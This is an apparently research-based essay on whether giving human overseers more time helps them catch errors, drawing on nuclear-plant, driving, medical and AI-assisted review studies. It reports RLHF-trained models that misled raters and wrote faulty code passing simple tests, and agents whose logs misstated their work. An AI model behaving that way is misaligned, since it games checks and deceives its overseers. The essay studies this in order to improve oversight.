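SPAR-H is a simpler method that regulators and industry widely use. The analyst starts with a standard error rate, 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action, and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as the time available and the quality of the instruments. If the operator has at least fifty times as long as the action requires, the analyst divides the standard rate by 100, giving 1 in 100,000. If instruments are missing or misleading, the analyst multiplies the standard rate by 50, giving 1 in 20.

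For an operator with misleading instruments and ample time, the multipliers give an error rate of 1 in 2,000, which is lower than the rate for an operator with good instruments and ordinary time. That is hard to believe if all the instruments support the same wrong conclusion, because extra time does not correct misleading evidence. The operator needs both time and another source of information to check the instruments against.

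These multipliers are engineering estimates. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* notes that the method's main manual does not clearly explain where they came from.

### What happened in a reactor simulator

Weston, Whitehead and Graves (1987) write in *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program* that THERP's time curves also rest mainly on expert opinion. They tested such opinion by asking operators and instructors at the LaSalle nuclear plant in Illinois to rate the difficulty of nine simulator drills. The ratings of how hard it was to choose the right action were unrelated to how long the crews had taken to choose it. Different people's ratings of a drill they had just finished often spanned almost the whole scale.

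Weston and colleagues then ran twelve teams of operators through simulations of severe accidents. They measured how long each team took to begin the right action after the signal that should have prompted it, and fitted a curve to the times for each of ten groups of actions. The next table compares two of these groups with the THERP estimates for the valve at the surge drum. The figures for the false signal were calculated from the curve's published parameters.

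| Time available | THERP: close the valve | Simulator: start equipment that failed to start itself | Simulator: override a false control signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% fail | 23% fail | 92% fail |
| 10 minutes | 10% fail | 8% fail | 53% fail |
| 30 minutes | 0.1% fail | 0.8% fail | 2% fail |

The columns need not match, because the tasks differ. The simulator results support the general claim that operators often fail when they have five minutes and seldom fail when they have thirty. They give less support to the very low failure rates that THERP assigns to longer periods. Crews took much longer to deal with the false signal, which no instrument directly showed to be false, than with equipment that had plainly failed to start. That result comes from a single scenario, but it fits the view that people need more time when they must first discover that their information is wrong.

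Weston and colleagues give an example that shows how little is known about rare failures. In it, a reactor core will be damaged in 70 minutes unless someone opens a valve by hand. Reaching and opening the valve takes 15 minutes, which leaves the crew 55 minutes to realise they must do so. The fitted curve gives a 0.14% chance that they will not realise in time, but the curve is based on only 18 observations. The 95% confidence limits run from 0.004% to 4.7%, a more than thousandfold range. If damage would occur after 25 minutes instead, the crew would have ten minutes to realise this, and the estimated risk would be 8.4%, or 60 times as high.

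The chance of making a mistake while opening the valve is only about 1 in 100,000 in this example. Almost all the risk comes from failing to work out what to do, which is also the part of the job an overseer of AI most needs time for.

A more basic limitation is that the failure rate in such curves cannot rise with time, however the crews behave. A crew that has not acted after ten minutes counts as a failure at ten minutes, and if it acts correctly at twelve, it counts as a success from then on. The curves measure how soon people reach the right answer, and their mathematical form assumes that everyone eventually does, which is not true of a crew that settles on a wrong explanation and never reconsiders.

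A slow response may also reflect sensible priorities. Crews took a median of 1.4 minutes to begin restoring electrical supplies needed for safety, but 11.2 minutes for outside supplies not needed for safety. They may have recognised both problems at once and dealt with the more urgent one first.

### Designing a plant so that nobody has to hurry

Reactor designers do not rely on operators to think quickly. A common rule requires automatic systems to keep the plant safe without operator action for a set period after an accident begins, often thirty minutes, though operators may intervene sooner.

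*Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, 1984) describes a draft US standard, ANSI N660, that applied similar reasoning to individual tasks. The designer takes the time between the start of an accident and when the plant would exceed a safety limit, then subtracts the delay before the first alarm and the time the equipment needs to take effect. If the plant would reach its limit after 20 minutes, the alarm sounds after one minute, and the pumps need four minutes to work, the operator has 15 minutes. If the standard requires more than that, the designer must automate the task. The draft required more time for rarer and more severe accidents, because operators would be under greater stress and less familiar with the procedures.

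Kozinsky and colleagues thought this approach relied too much on time. They agreed that too little time can guarantee failure, but warned that "sufficient time alone will not guarantee reliable operation". After comparing simulator results with records of real events, researchers in their programme concluded that response time alone was a poor basis for deciding which tasks to give operators.

The thirty-minute rule also protects operators only while the automatic systems work. Nespoli and Ditali consider a surge drum whose automatic shutdown fails, leaving the operator at most five minutes, and possibly less than one, to shut it down by hand. Under THERP, he has a 50% chance of failing with five minutes and is almost certain to fail with three or fewer. Nespoli and Ditali recommend independent automatic shutdown systems for accidents that develop very quickly, and would rely on the operator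 only if the equipment can survive long enough for him to act. An AI system that usually stops itself before doing harm would pose the same problem if its human overseer had to step in only after that safeguard failed.

### Drivers who have to take back control

Drivers of partly automated cars have even less time to decide. The car drives itself until it reaches a situation it cannot handle, then signals the driver to take over. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over! How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning. Drivers given five seconds decided sooner but generally handled the situation worse than those given seven.

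Two seconds can matter this much because a driver who has been doing something else must first find out where the other cars are. She can use the extra time to look at the road and her mirrors, which gives her new information.

When drivers get a longer warning before taking over from an automated car, they do not use all the extra time to make better decisions. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) compared 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was more urgent. With a longer warning, a driver may start later, so adding five seconds will not always give her five more seconds of useful preparation.

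### Doctors who were told to slow down

More time does not always help professionals. In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), Norman, Sherbino and colleagues asked junior doctors to diagnose written cases on a computer, telling some to work quickly and others to be careful and thorough. The second group spent about twenty seconds longer on each case but was no more accurate.

ALQahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016) seem to contradict this in *Does Time Pressure Have a Negative Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy?* Some junior doctors in the study received a message after each case that they were behind schedule. They worked faster and made 37% more errors than those who received no such message.

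The two results are compatible. Doctors in the first experiment could stop when they felt ready, even if their instructions encouraged speed. Those told to take care spent longer, but by then more thought about the same written facts achieved little. The message about being behind schedule may have made doctors stop before they reached that point. It may also have made them anxious, so lost time may not explain the whole increase in errors.

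Neither experiment let the doctors use extra time to examine the patient again or order a blood test, as they might in a hospital. A patent examiner with more hours can run another search, and a control-room operator can check a suspicious reading against a second gauge. Extra time helped these professionals most when they still needed evidence and could get it, and helped little when they had already read the evidence in front of them.

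An organisation can test whether the people reviewing its AI agents need longer by letting them take as long as they like over a sample of requests and recording what they do with the time. If they open the agent's logs, rerun its tests and change their verdicts as a result, the normal time limit is probably too short. If they only reread the agent's summary, the organisation should first give them something better to check.

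## Do people catch more AI mistakes when they have longer to look?

People often rely more on AI advice when they are hurried, but they do not always miss more of its mistakes as a result. Pathologists make a good test case because they routinely judge by eye, within seconds, what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. Some genetic tests work only when that share is above a minimum, so a bad estimate can lead to the wrong treatment.

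Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate this share in 20 images. Two weeks later the experts judged the same images again, this time with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round they had a ten-second countdown for half the images and no limit for the rest. The researchers measured each expert's reliance on the AI as

|F − I| / (|F − I| + |F − A|),

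where I is her own earlier estimate, A is the AI's estimate and F is her final answer. The result is 0 if she keeps her own estimate and 1 if she adopts the AI's. It averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. For an expert who had first said 30% and then saw the AI suggest 50%, that is the difference between a final answer of 39.6% and one of 40.8%.

Even this small difference may not all come from reliance on the AI. The measure counts any change from the first estimate, including changes unrelated to the AI. When the experts worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points, so two hurried estimates of the same image would tend to differ more than two unhurried ones even if the AI had no influence.

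Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often experts correctly judged whether a sample passed a 25% threshold, then switched to the wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements (about 7%) with the countdown and the same number without it. The average error in these cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, which the researchers take as a sign that time pressure makes such mistakes more severe. But with only 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

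On average, the AI made the experts more accurate. When they had its help, the countdown raised their error only from 11.7 to 12.2 points, so relying on its advice when short of time may have been sensible.

Studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people under time pressure relied on it more and another in which they relied on it less. Some researchers still treat it as settled that hurried people rely more on AI. *Offloading Score* (2026) used this assumption to test a new measure of reliance. It gave 20 people one hour and another 20 four hours to build web applications with AI tools, and checked whether the measure came out higher for the hurried group.

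### Ten seconds or twenty-five

The best evidence that extra time helps people reject bad AI advice comes from an experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), in which 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course. They saw an AI's prediction along with facts such as each student's absences and past failures, and the researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate. Each person had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, in randomly ordered blocks, and could not move on early. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction to see whether people would notice.

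People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with about 10% of the other predictions at every time limit, so a general rise in suspicion does not explain the gain. The size of the gain is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the effect of 15 extra seconds runs from about 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

The AI was also wrong in about a quarter of the 28 cases that the researchers had left unaltered, but participants did not disagree with those predictions more often when they had more time. A reversed prediction is fairly easy to catch because the student's details point the other way. When an AI makes its own mistake, the details are often misleading and can mislead a person too. An organisation that tests its reviewers by inserting outputs it knows are wrong may therefore overestimate how many real mistakes extra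 time would catch.

A follow-up experiment with 479 people used the AI's own mistakes. The researchers gave the AI less information about each student than the participants had, so that people could sometimes know better. The table shows how often each group was right when the AI was unsure and wrong.

| What people saw | Seconds per case | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 25 | 61.8% |
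| AI prediction, equal time for every case | 17.5 | 36.4% |
| AI prediction, time set at random | 10 or 25 | 36.2% |
| AI prediction, more time when the AI was unsure | 25 | 37.5% |
| The same, with a note that the AI was unsure | 25 | 43.8% |

Giving people seven and a half more seconds made almost no difference to how well they caught the AI's mistakes. They did better when they were also told that the AI was unsure, but no group was told this without getting the extra time, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Hiding the AI's prediction made a much larger difference than either. It also removed the benefit of the AI's correct predictions, and accuracy over all cases was between 61% and 62% in every group.

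Reviewers can also answer for themselves before they see the AI's answer. Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang (2023) tested this order in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, and people with more time were more likely to drop their own answer and accept the AI's. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, suggest that time pressure makes people stick with whichever answer came first. If so, extra time makes reviewers more willing to give up the AI's answer if they saw it first, or their own if they started with that.

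Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation also takes longer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which hurried people who saw the recommendation at the start answered faster than those who had to decide first, and were about as accurate.

### When people choose how long to take

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) set no time limit. Its 52 participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong on 12 of the 40 pictures. Johnson told some participants that the disease was mild and that they could earn a small bonus. The others were told that it was life-threatening and could earn three times as much.

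Johnson then looked at cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer over a decision were more likely to stick to their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. When a decision took one standard deviation longer, the odds of rejecting wrong advice were about three times as high, and the odds of accepting right advice were 42% lower. Starting from the group's median rates, that would mean rejecting wrong advice about 69% of the time instead of 42%, and accepting right advice about 48% of the time instead of 61%. The estimates are too uncertain to show whether people who took longer were better at telling right advice from wrong or only less willing to change their answers.

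In the high-stakes group, the link between taking longer and rejecting wrong advice disappeared. The published odds ratios, 3.09 for time and 0.32 for the change at high stakes, multiply to about 1. This conflicts with Johnson's statement that these participants increasingly deferred to incorrect advice as they took longer. The high-stakes group as a whole took longer and accepted more wrong advice. Johnson assigned the stakes at random, so the stakes probably caused both. This result does not show that the extra time did any harm, because the high stakes may also have made people anxious.

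People chose how long to take, as the chess players did, so this correlation is weaker evidence than results from an imposed time limit. Someone who notices something odd about a picture may both study it for longer and overrule the AI, but making other people wait would not give them the same doubt. When researchers set the time at random, doubts and difficult cases are split about equally between the short and long conditions. The rise from 48% to 67% is therefore more informative than Johnson's threefold odds, even though it covers a range of only 15 seconds.

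### Wrong answers that look right

The AI systems in these experiments gave a number or a verdict. A language model can also produce arguments for its answer, and developers often train it on human approval. In the usual method, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers adjust the first model until the second predicts high ratings for its outputs. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects the people who check the outputs.

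The 35 raters for the reading task had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could see the model's answer and argument. Ten other raters, all students with programming experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The table shows how often the raters approved wrong outputs.

| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
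|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of answers and arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

The training barely improved the models' actual accuracy. The raters also kept up their effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

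Raters had three minutes for the reading task, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take about 16 minutes to read. A rater could read about a fifth of the passage and had to search the rest or guess. Readers without a time limit had established the right answers, so more time would probably have prevented many of the false approvals. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limits, so they could not measure how many.

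Giving more time to the people whose ratings train the model may not be enough. In the first row of the table, those people had no time limit, and false approvals still rose by 24 points. Either they rewarded persuasive arguments for wrong answers, or the model that learned to predict their ratings predicted them inaccurately.

The programming task shows how training can defeat a reviewer's usual checks. The raters usually wrote two or three simple tests per program, which Wen and colleagues imitated by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model wrote faulty programs that passed every test the raters tried and were harder to read. Another ten minutes of similar tests would have found little, but one very large or unusual input might have exposed the fault in seconds. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models' remaining mistakes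 misled people far less often.

These models were small even by 2024 standards, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. But reviewers still approve many plausible mistakes made by much stronger models.

### Reviewing what an agent did

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology firm took part in each study. The agent's interface shows a list of its steps, with summaries and screenshots.

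In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. They completed 31 attempts at three set tasks, and 16 ended with a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Six times the agent could not find the child price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the log listed three items for a shopping cart that held two. The participant believed the log, and would have caught the mistake by looking at the cart but not by reading the log for longer.

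Next, the researchers tried three ways to summarise a finished task and asked people whether the agent's answer was right.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 7 minutes |
| Short explanation with links to evidence | 52% | 5 minutes |
| List of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 9 minutes |

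People caught fewer mistakes in seven minutes with the flowchart than in five with the linked explanation. Several of those who approved a wrong answer said the agent's steps had looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the steps but not how well the agent carried them out. The list of requirements worked best but also took longest, partly because people using it went back to the full log more often. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the differences may be due to task difficulty.

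For the last study, the researchers built the list into the agent's interface and compared this version with the original interface. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, half of which the agent had done incorrectly. A timer turned red after five minutes but did not stop them. The counts in the first row below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Original interface | New interface |
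|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught the mistake | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average time when they missed it | 252 seconds | 234 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed it (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People who missed a mistake had looked for about as long as people who caught one, and on average both groups stopped before the five minutes were up. Most seem to have stopped because they were satisfied. But the timer may have hurried some, and people again chose how long to look, so a longer minimum might still have helped.

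Participants often spent their time checking the arithmetic, or whether the screenshots matched the text, when the mistake was in another part of the work. The new interface also put a green tick beside every requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the agent had not met it. That may be why participants felt surer of their wrong approvals without catching more mistakes.

Reviewers therefore probably missed more of these mistakes because of the display than because of limited time. If a record leaves out the faulty reasoning, spending longer on it won't reveal the fault. Extra time helps more when reviewers can look beyond the record, and many participants in the last study opened the websites and redid the task themselves. That is practical when the task is to look up the price of an aquarium ticket, but not when it would take an expert 27 hours.

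The agent in the last study ran on GPT-5, which is far more capable than the models Wen and colleagues trained, and people still approved 11 of its 24 wrong answers under each interface. The study did not include a version of the model from before it was trained on human approval, so it cannot show whether that training made the mistakes more convincing.

### What developers do with the time they have

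Outside the laboratory, reviewers may not use the time available to them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent as it worked and mostly reviewed its code afterwards.

Many of the developers took shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, accepted code because it passed the tests, or skimmed a summary of the changes. Agents produce a lot of code, and developers find it harder to understand than their own. Each time an agent fixes one problem it may alter something else, so a careful reviewer has to read everything again. Some did, including one developer who approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly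 how it worked.

Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at the same company as the researchers, and interviews can show people's habits but not how many mistakes those habits let through. Still, the interviews suggest that longer review slots alone may make little difference. A developer who trusts passing tests can finish early and start another agent. She would catch more mistakes if she spent the extra time checking the tests, since the rest of her review depends on them.

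### Faster and more accurate at once

Better evidence can sometimes improve a review while shortening it. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests a year from debt collectors for judgments against people who have not responded to a lawsuit. Court staff spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 requests the court had granted. The court should not have entered any judgment in 4% of them, because of a major defect, and should have reduced the amount in another 10%.

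The researchers then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases to review, with up to ten minutes per case. The students did half of the reviews with an AI assistant that judged whether a case met each requirement and linked its judgments to highlighted passages in the files. If a student ran out of time, the system marked the remaining requirements as satisfied, just as a patent examiner's unfinished check results in approval.

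Students with the assistant were right on about 94% of requirements, compared with 88% for those without it, and they were 26% faster. The times imply that a whole case took roughly six minutes without the assistant and a little over four with it. Both are well below the ten-minute deadline, so the assistant did more than help people finish in time. It also found evidence for them in files that averaged 55 pages. Errors fell by 62% on the balance of the debt and by 47% on the date of the last payment, and a reviewer may have to search many pages to find either one.

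The gain in caught defects was uneven. Students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 requests for too much money, while students without it caught 11. For defects that should have stopped the judgment altogether, students with the assistant caught nine of 11, only one more than students without it. Much of the remaining improvement came from fewer wrong rejections. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some on points that unaided students got right.

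The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in one part of the audit, although six had defects serious enough to rule out judgment. The students' better record may be due to their longer time limit or to their explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks. No experiment has separated the two effects.

This kind of help can also work for experts under time pressure. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 medical professionals limited time to decide on emergency treatment for 12 simulated patients. The professionals made more correct decisions with an AI's summary and recommendation than with no AI, and took no longer, even though the recommendation was sometimes wrong.

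### When the reviewer does not know the subject

The law students could do their job after 80 minutes of training because the requirements were exact and the evidence was in the files. Checking much of AI's work takes knowledge that nobody can learn in an afternoon. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed trusted agents most on subjects they knew least about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

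The pathologists with more years of experience relied less on the AI. Moving up one experience bracket, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15, was associated with a fall of 0.06 on the reliance measure, which is as large as the effect of removing the countdown.

Results on GPQA, a 2023 set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, suggest that more time can be of little help to people without the right expertise. Experts in the relevant field answered about 65% of the questions correctly. Skilled people from other fields got about 34% right, even though they spent about half an hour on each question and could use the web freely. Guessing would have given them 25%.

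They were answering questions rather than checking an AI's answers, and a good explanation can make an answer much easier to check than to find. But an explanation can also contain a mistake that only an expert would recognise. In the drift-diffusion model, a reviewer who cannot recognise the mistake has a drift close to zero. Suppose she can tell right answers from wrong ones 54% of the time after half an hour. To reach 84%, she would need about a hundred times as long, or 50 hours, even if she kept learning at the same rate. An organisation would do better to have an expert check this kind of work for half an hour.

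## Can thinking for longer make one person's judgement worse?

In the 1970s, the psychologist Abraham Tesser and his colleagues found that people who think about something without getting new information often end up holding their original opinion more strongly. Psychologists call this attitude polarization. If it happens to an overseer who starts with a good impression of an AI's proposal, more time would make her more likely to approve it, even if it is harmful.

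### Stronger opinions from thought alone

Tesser and Conlee reported in 1975 that the longer people thought about a political issue or a news photograph, the more likely they were to move further in the direction they already leaned. Polarization increased steadily between 30 and 90 seconds of thought, and increased more between 90 seconds and three minutes.

*Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change* (Tesser and Cowan, 1975), which reports an experiment from the same year, shows roughly how large the effect is. Sixty-four students read four- or eight-adjective descriptions of invented people and rated how much they liked each person, from −7 to +7. For each student, the researchers picked four people the student had rated moderately strongly, two positively and two negatively. The student reread each description, handed it back, and spent 90 seconds either thinking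 about the person or answering general-knowledge questions. Then the student rated the person again.

Ratings became more extreme 52% of the time after thought and 39% after distraction. Ratings vary a little whenever people repeat them, so the 39% is a baseline, and thought added about 13 percentage points. The whole difference came from the short descriptions with four adjectives, where the average rating moved 0.53 points away from neutral after thought and 0.34 points towards it after distraction. With eight adjectives, it moved about an eighth of a point towards neutral in both groups.

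Tesser and Cowan explain this by saying that people fill in gaps in a description. A student who reads that someone is warm and honest may infer that he is also generous, then count the generosity as another reason to like him. A longer description leaves less room for such guesses. But when the students listed their thoughts about each person, those who had spent 90 seconds thinking listed no more that fitted their first impression than those who had been distracted. The researchers think the distracted students caught up during the listing task because it had no time limit. An earlier experiment had found the expected difference, so the gap-filling explanation is plausible but uncertain.

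Other psychologists have proposed different mechanisms. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) suspected that when people think about something, they silently repeat their verdict on it, and that the repetition makes the verdict more extreme. Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, looked instead at people's confidence in their own thoughts, since people rely more on thoughts they feel surer of. If either account is right, a reviewer could become more favourable to a plan without thinking of any new reason to support it.

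The kind of thinking may also matter. According to *Message-induced polarization and depolarization* (2005), earlier research suggests that simply thinking about a topic should make attitudes more extreme, while analysing the reasons for those attitudes should moderate them.

### Reading evidence with an opinion already formed

People given new evidence may still interpret it to fit what they already believe, which psychologists call biased assimilation. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper showed 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the first study as better conducted by 3.1 points, while opponents favored the second by 1.8 points. After reading both studies, each group also reported that its views had become stronger.

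The students saw each study's result first, then read about its methods, critics' objections and the researchers' replies. The table shows how much the students said their support for the death penalty had changed at each stage.

| Study | Supporters, result only | Supporters, with details | Opponents, result only | Opponents, with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executions deter murder | +1.3 | +0.8 | +0.4 | −0.9 |
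| Executions do not deter murder | −0.7 | +0.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

At first, both groups said their views had shifted toward each result. After reading the details, each group said the unwelcome study had strengthened its original view. The extra reading seems to have done harm, because people found reasons in the details to dismiss a result they had begun to accept.

The evidence for that reversal is weak. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) repeated the experiment with 118 people. It found the same biased ratings and reports of stronger views, but these participants already leaned slightly away from the unwelcome result at the start.

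Guess and Coppock also argue that the original design cannot show how evidence affects people, because everyone read the same mix of studies. In their own experiment, they randomly varied how many studies on each side a person read. Among people with moderate views, each study that supported deterrence raised belief in it by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each study against it lowered belief by about as much. People with extreme views also moved in the direction of the evidence, although the effect of supportive studies on them was too small to distinguish from zero.

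Asking people how much their views have changed also seems to exaggerate polarization. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that instead compared opinions before and after has found polarization. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* concludes, however, that mixed evidence does make some people more extreme, though infrequently. An overseer who likes an AI system may therefore call a critical audit shoddy and still trust the system a little less after reading it.

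### Whether better reasoners are more biased

In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Kahan (2013) measured how carefully people think with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. The highest scorers were the most likely to judge evidence in a way that suited their politics. Kahan's explanation is that beliefs on divisive issues show loyalty to a group, so people use their reasoning skills to protect the beliefs their group shares. If so, they might also use extra thinking time to protect those beliefs.

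A larger test did not support this. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to interpret small tables of figures on five contentious issues. People read the tables more accurately when the figures suited their politics, but those who were better with numbers were more accurate whichever side the figures favoured.

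Both studies compare different people, so experiments that vary how long similar people can think are more informative. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) showed 1,012 people political headlines from social media, half of them false. Most participants had to judge each headline within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, and could then reconsider for as long as they liked. The rest answered once, with no time limit.

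Reconsidering made people less likely to believe false headlines and barely changed their belief in true ones. The published coefficients imply that the odds of believing a false headline fell by about a third. People were more likely to believe headlines that suited their party, but extra thought did not strengthen this tendency.

On headlines that went against their politics, the rushed first answer did leave people less accurate, even after they reconsidered, than those who had answered only once, at their own pace. An approval system that demands a provisional verdict before a full review could similarly make the final judgement less accurate.

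The same researchers found that thinking longer about climate change improved some people's judgement and worsened others'. *Reasoning about climate change* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2023) reports two experiments in which Americans rated how far they agreed with arguments for and against the view that humans are warming the planet. Some had 28 seconds per argument and a dot pattern to remember, while others had no time limit. With unlimited time, people who already accepted human-caused climate change agreed eight or nine points less with the arguments against it. People who rejected it agreed with those arguments more, by 13 points in one experiment and 10 in the other. Once the researchers allowed for these prior beliefs, extra thought did not increase the influence of party loyalty.

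Because only about 15% of the participants rejected human-caused climate change, the group's average agreement with the misleading arguments fell by about five points, even though that 15% came to agree with them more. If each side's views had shifted by the same amount in a group where about 40% started out wrong, the group would barely have improved on average. Whether thinking for longer improves a team's judgement can therefore depend on how many of its members are right to begin with.

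These results don't show whether the participants were reasoning honestly. Someone with good grounds for a belief should be suspicious of an argument against it, and an observer may not be able to tell that suspicion from an excuse to dismiss the argument. Bago and colleagues favour the honest explanation but accept that their data fit both. They also found that extra thought strengthened the influence of prior beliefs most when the argument was unfamiliar. A reviewer who meets an unfamiliar technical claim may spend her extra minutes comparing it with her general opinion of the AI. Both the headline and climate experiments combined the time limit with a memory task, so they cannot isolate the effect of time.

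### Whether distraction beats thought

A bolder theory is that conscious thought makes complicated choices worse. In 2004 and 2006, the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues argued that people make these choices better if they do something else for a few minutes while the unconscious mind weighs the options.

*On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual test. Participants read 12 facts about each of four cars, one at a time, such as whether the car has good mileage. They then spend three minutes either thinking about the cars or solving a word puzzle, and choose one. The right answer is the car with the most good features. In six experiments by the theory's supporters, with 322 participants in total, 62% chose correctly after the puzzle and only 31% after thinking about the cars, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

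Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the test with 399 students, under the conditions that supporters had said would produce the largest benefit. Each student made one choice after thinking and another after the puzzle. They were right 58% of the time after thinking and 62% after the puzzle, a difference that could easily arise by chance. On each student's first choice alone, they were right 55.6% of the time after thinking and 55.2% after the puzzle.

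The researchers also combined 61 results from this kind of experiment. Twelve significantly favoured distraction, four favoured deliberation, and 45 showed no clear difference. The twelve came from the less precise studies, which suggests that small studies with the opposite result often went unpublished. A correction for the missing studies reduced the average benefit of distraction from 0.15 standard deviations to 0.02. The correction relies on a guess about what those studies would have found, so the large experiment is firmer evidence against the theory. Acker's *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making* had already found little support for the theory in 17 experiments.

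The replication also gives little support for long deliberation, though the extra time did no harm. Students who could stop whenever they liked took 23 seconds on average and were right 57% of the time. Those who had to wait the full three minutes were right 59% of the time, not a significant improvement. The list of features had disappeared by then, so they could only search their memories. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that most students had made up their minds while reading and spent the remaining time looking for reasons to support their choice.

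### Becoming more certain and becoming more wrong

Tesser and Cowan's students rated people who did not exist, so their ratings could not be mistaken. Experiments of this kind measure how extreme an opinion is, and a more extreme opinion may be a better one. For example, a reviewer who is 70% sure that a request is safe, then reads the agent's log and becomes 99% sure, has probably improved her judgement.

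Suppose a reviewer gives each of 100 requests a 90% chance of being safe. She is right on average, so ten are harmful. Her employer wants her to approve a request only if she is at least 95% sure it is safe, so she would approve none of them. If she thinks for ten more minutes without checking anything and talks herself into being 97% sure that each one is safe, she will approve all 100, including the ten harmful ones.

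If she spends the ten minutes reading the logs, her confidence might rise to 99% on about 90 requests and fall to 10% on the other ten. She would then approve the 90, of which about one is harmful, and block the ten, of which about one is safe. Her confidence rises on most requests whether or not she reads the logs, but only reading them helps her identify the harmful ones.

If a reviewer uses evidence honestly, her confidence must sometimes fall as well as rise. Her average confidence after reading the logs is still about 90%, because 90 requests at 99% and ten at 10% average out to that. This is a general rule of probability, because if a reviewer could predict that more thought would make her more confident on average, she ought to be more confident already.

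An organisation can use this rule to test its reviewers. It could ask some of them how likely each request is to be safe, before and after extra time, and include requests that it knows to be harmful. If their confidence that the requests are safe rises as much for the harmful ones as for the safe ones, they are using the time to rationalise. Stating a first answer can make people stick to it, so other reviewers should answer only once, for comparison.

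### An overseer who starts with a good impression

An AI agent might ask permission to delete old customer records, with a four-line summary that describes the plan as tested, reversible and routine. If the overseer likes the plan at first and has only the summary to go on, she is in much the same position as a student with four adjectives. She may infer from "tested" that the agent has practised restoring the records, and from "reversible" that a recent backup exists. Each guess makes the plan seem safer, though she has checked neither.

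A longer summary might leave the overseer less to guess, as eight adjectives did in the laboratory. But if the same agent wrote the whole summary and is wrong about its own plan, the extra detail could mislead her further.

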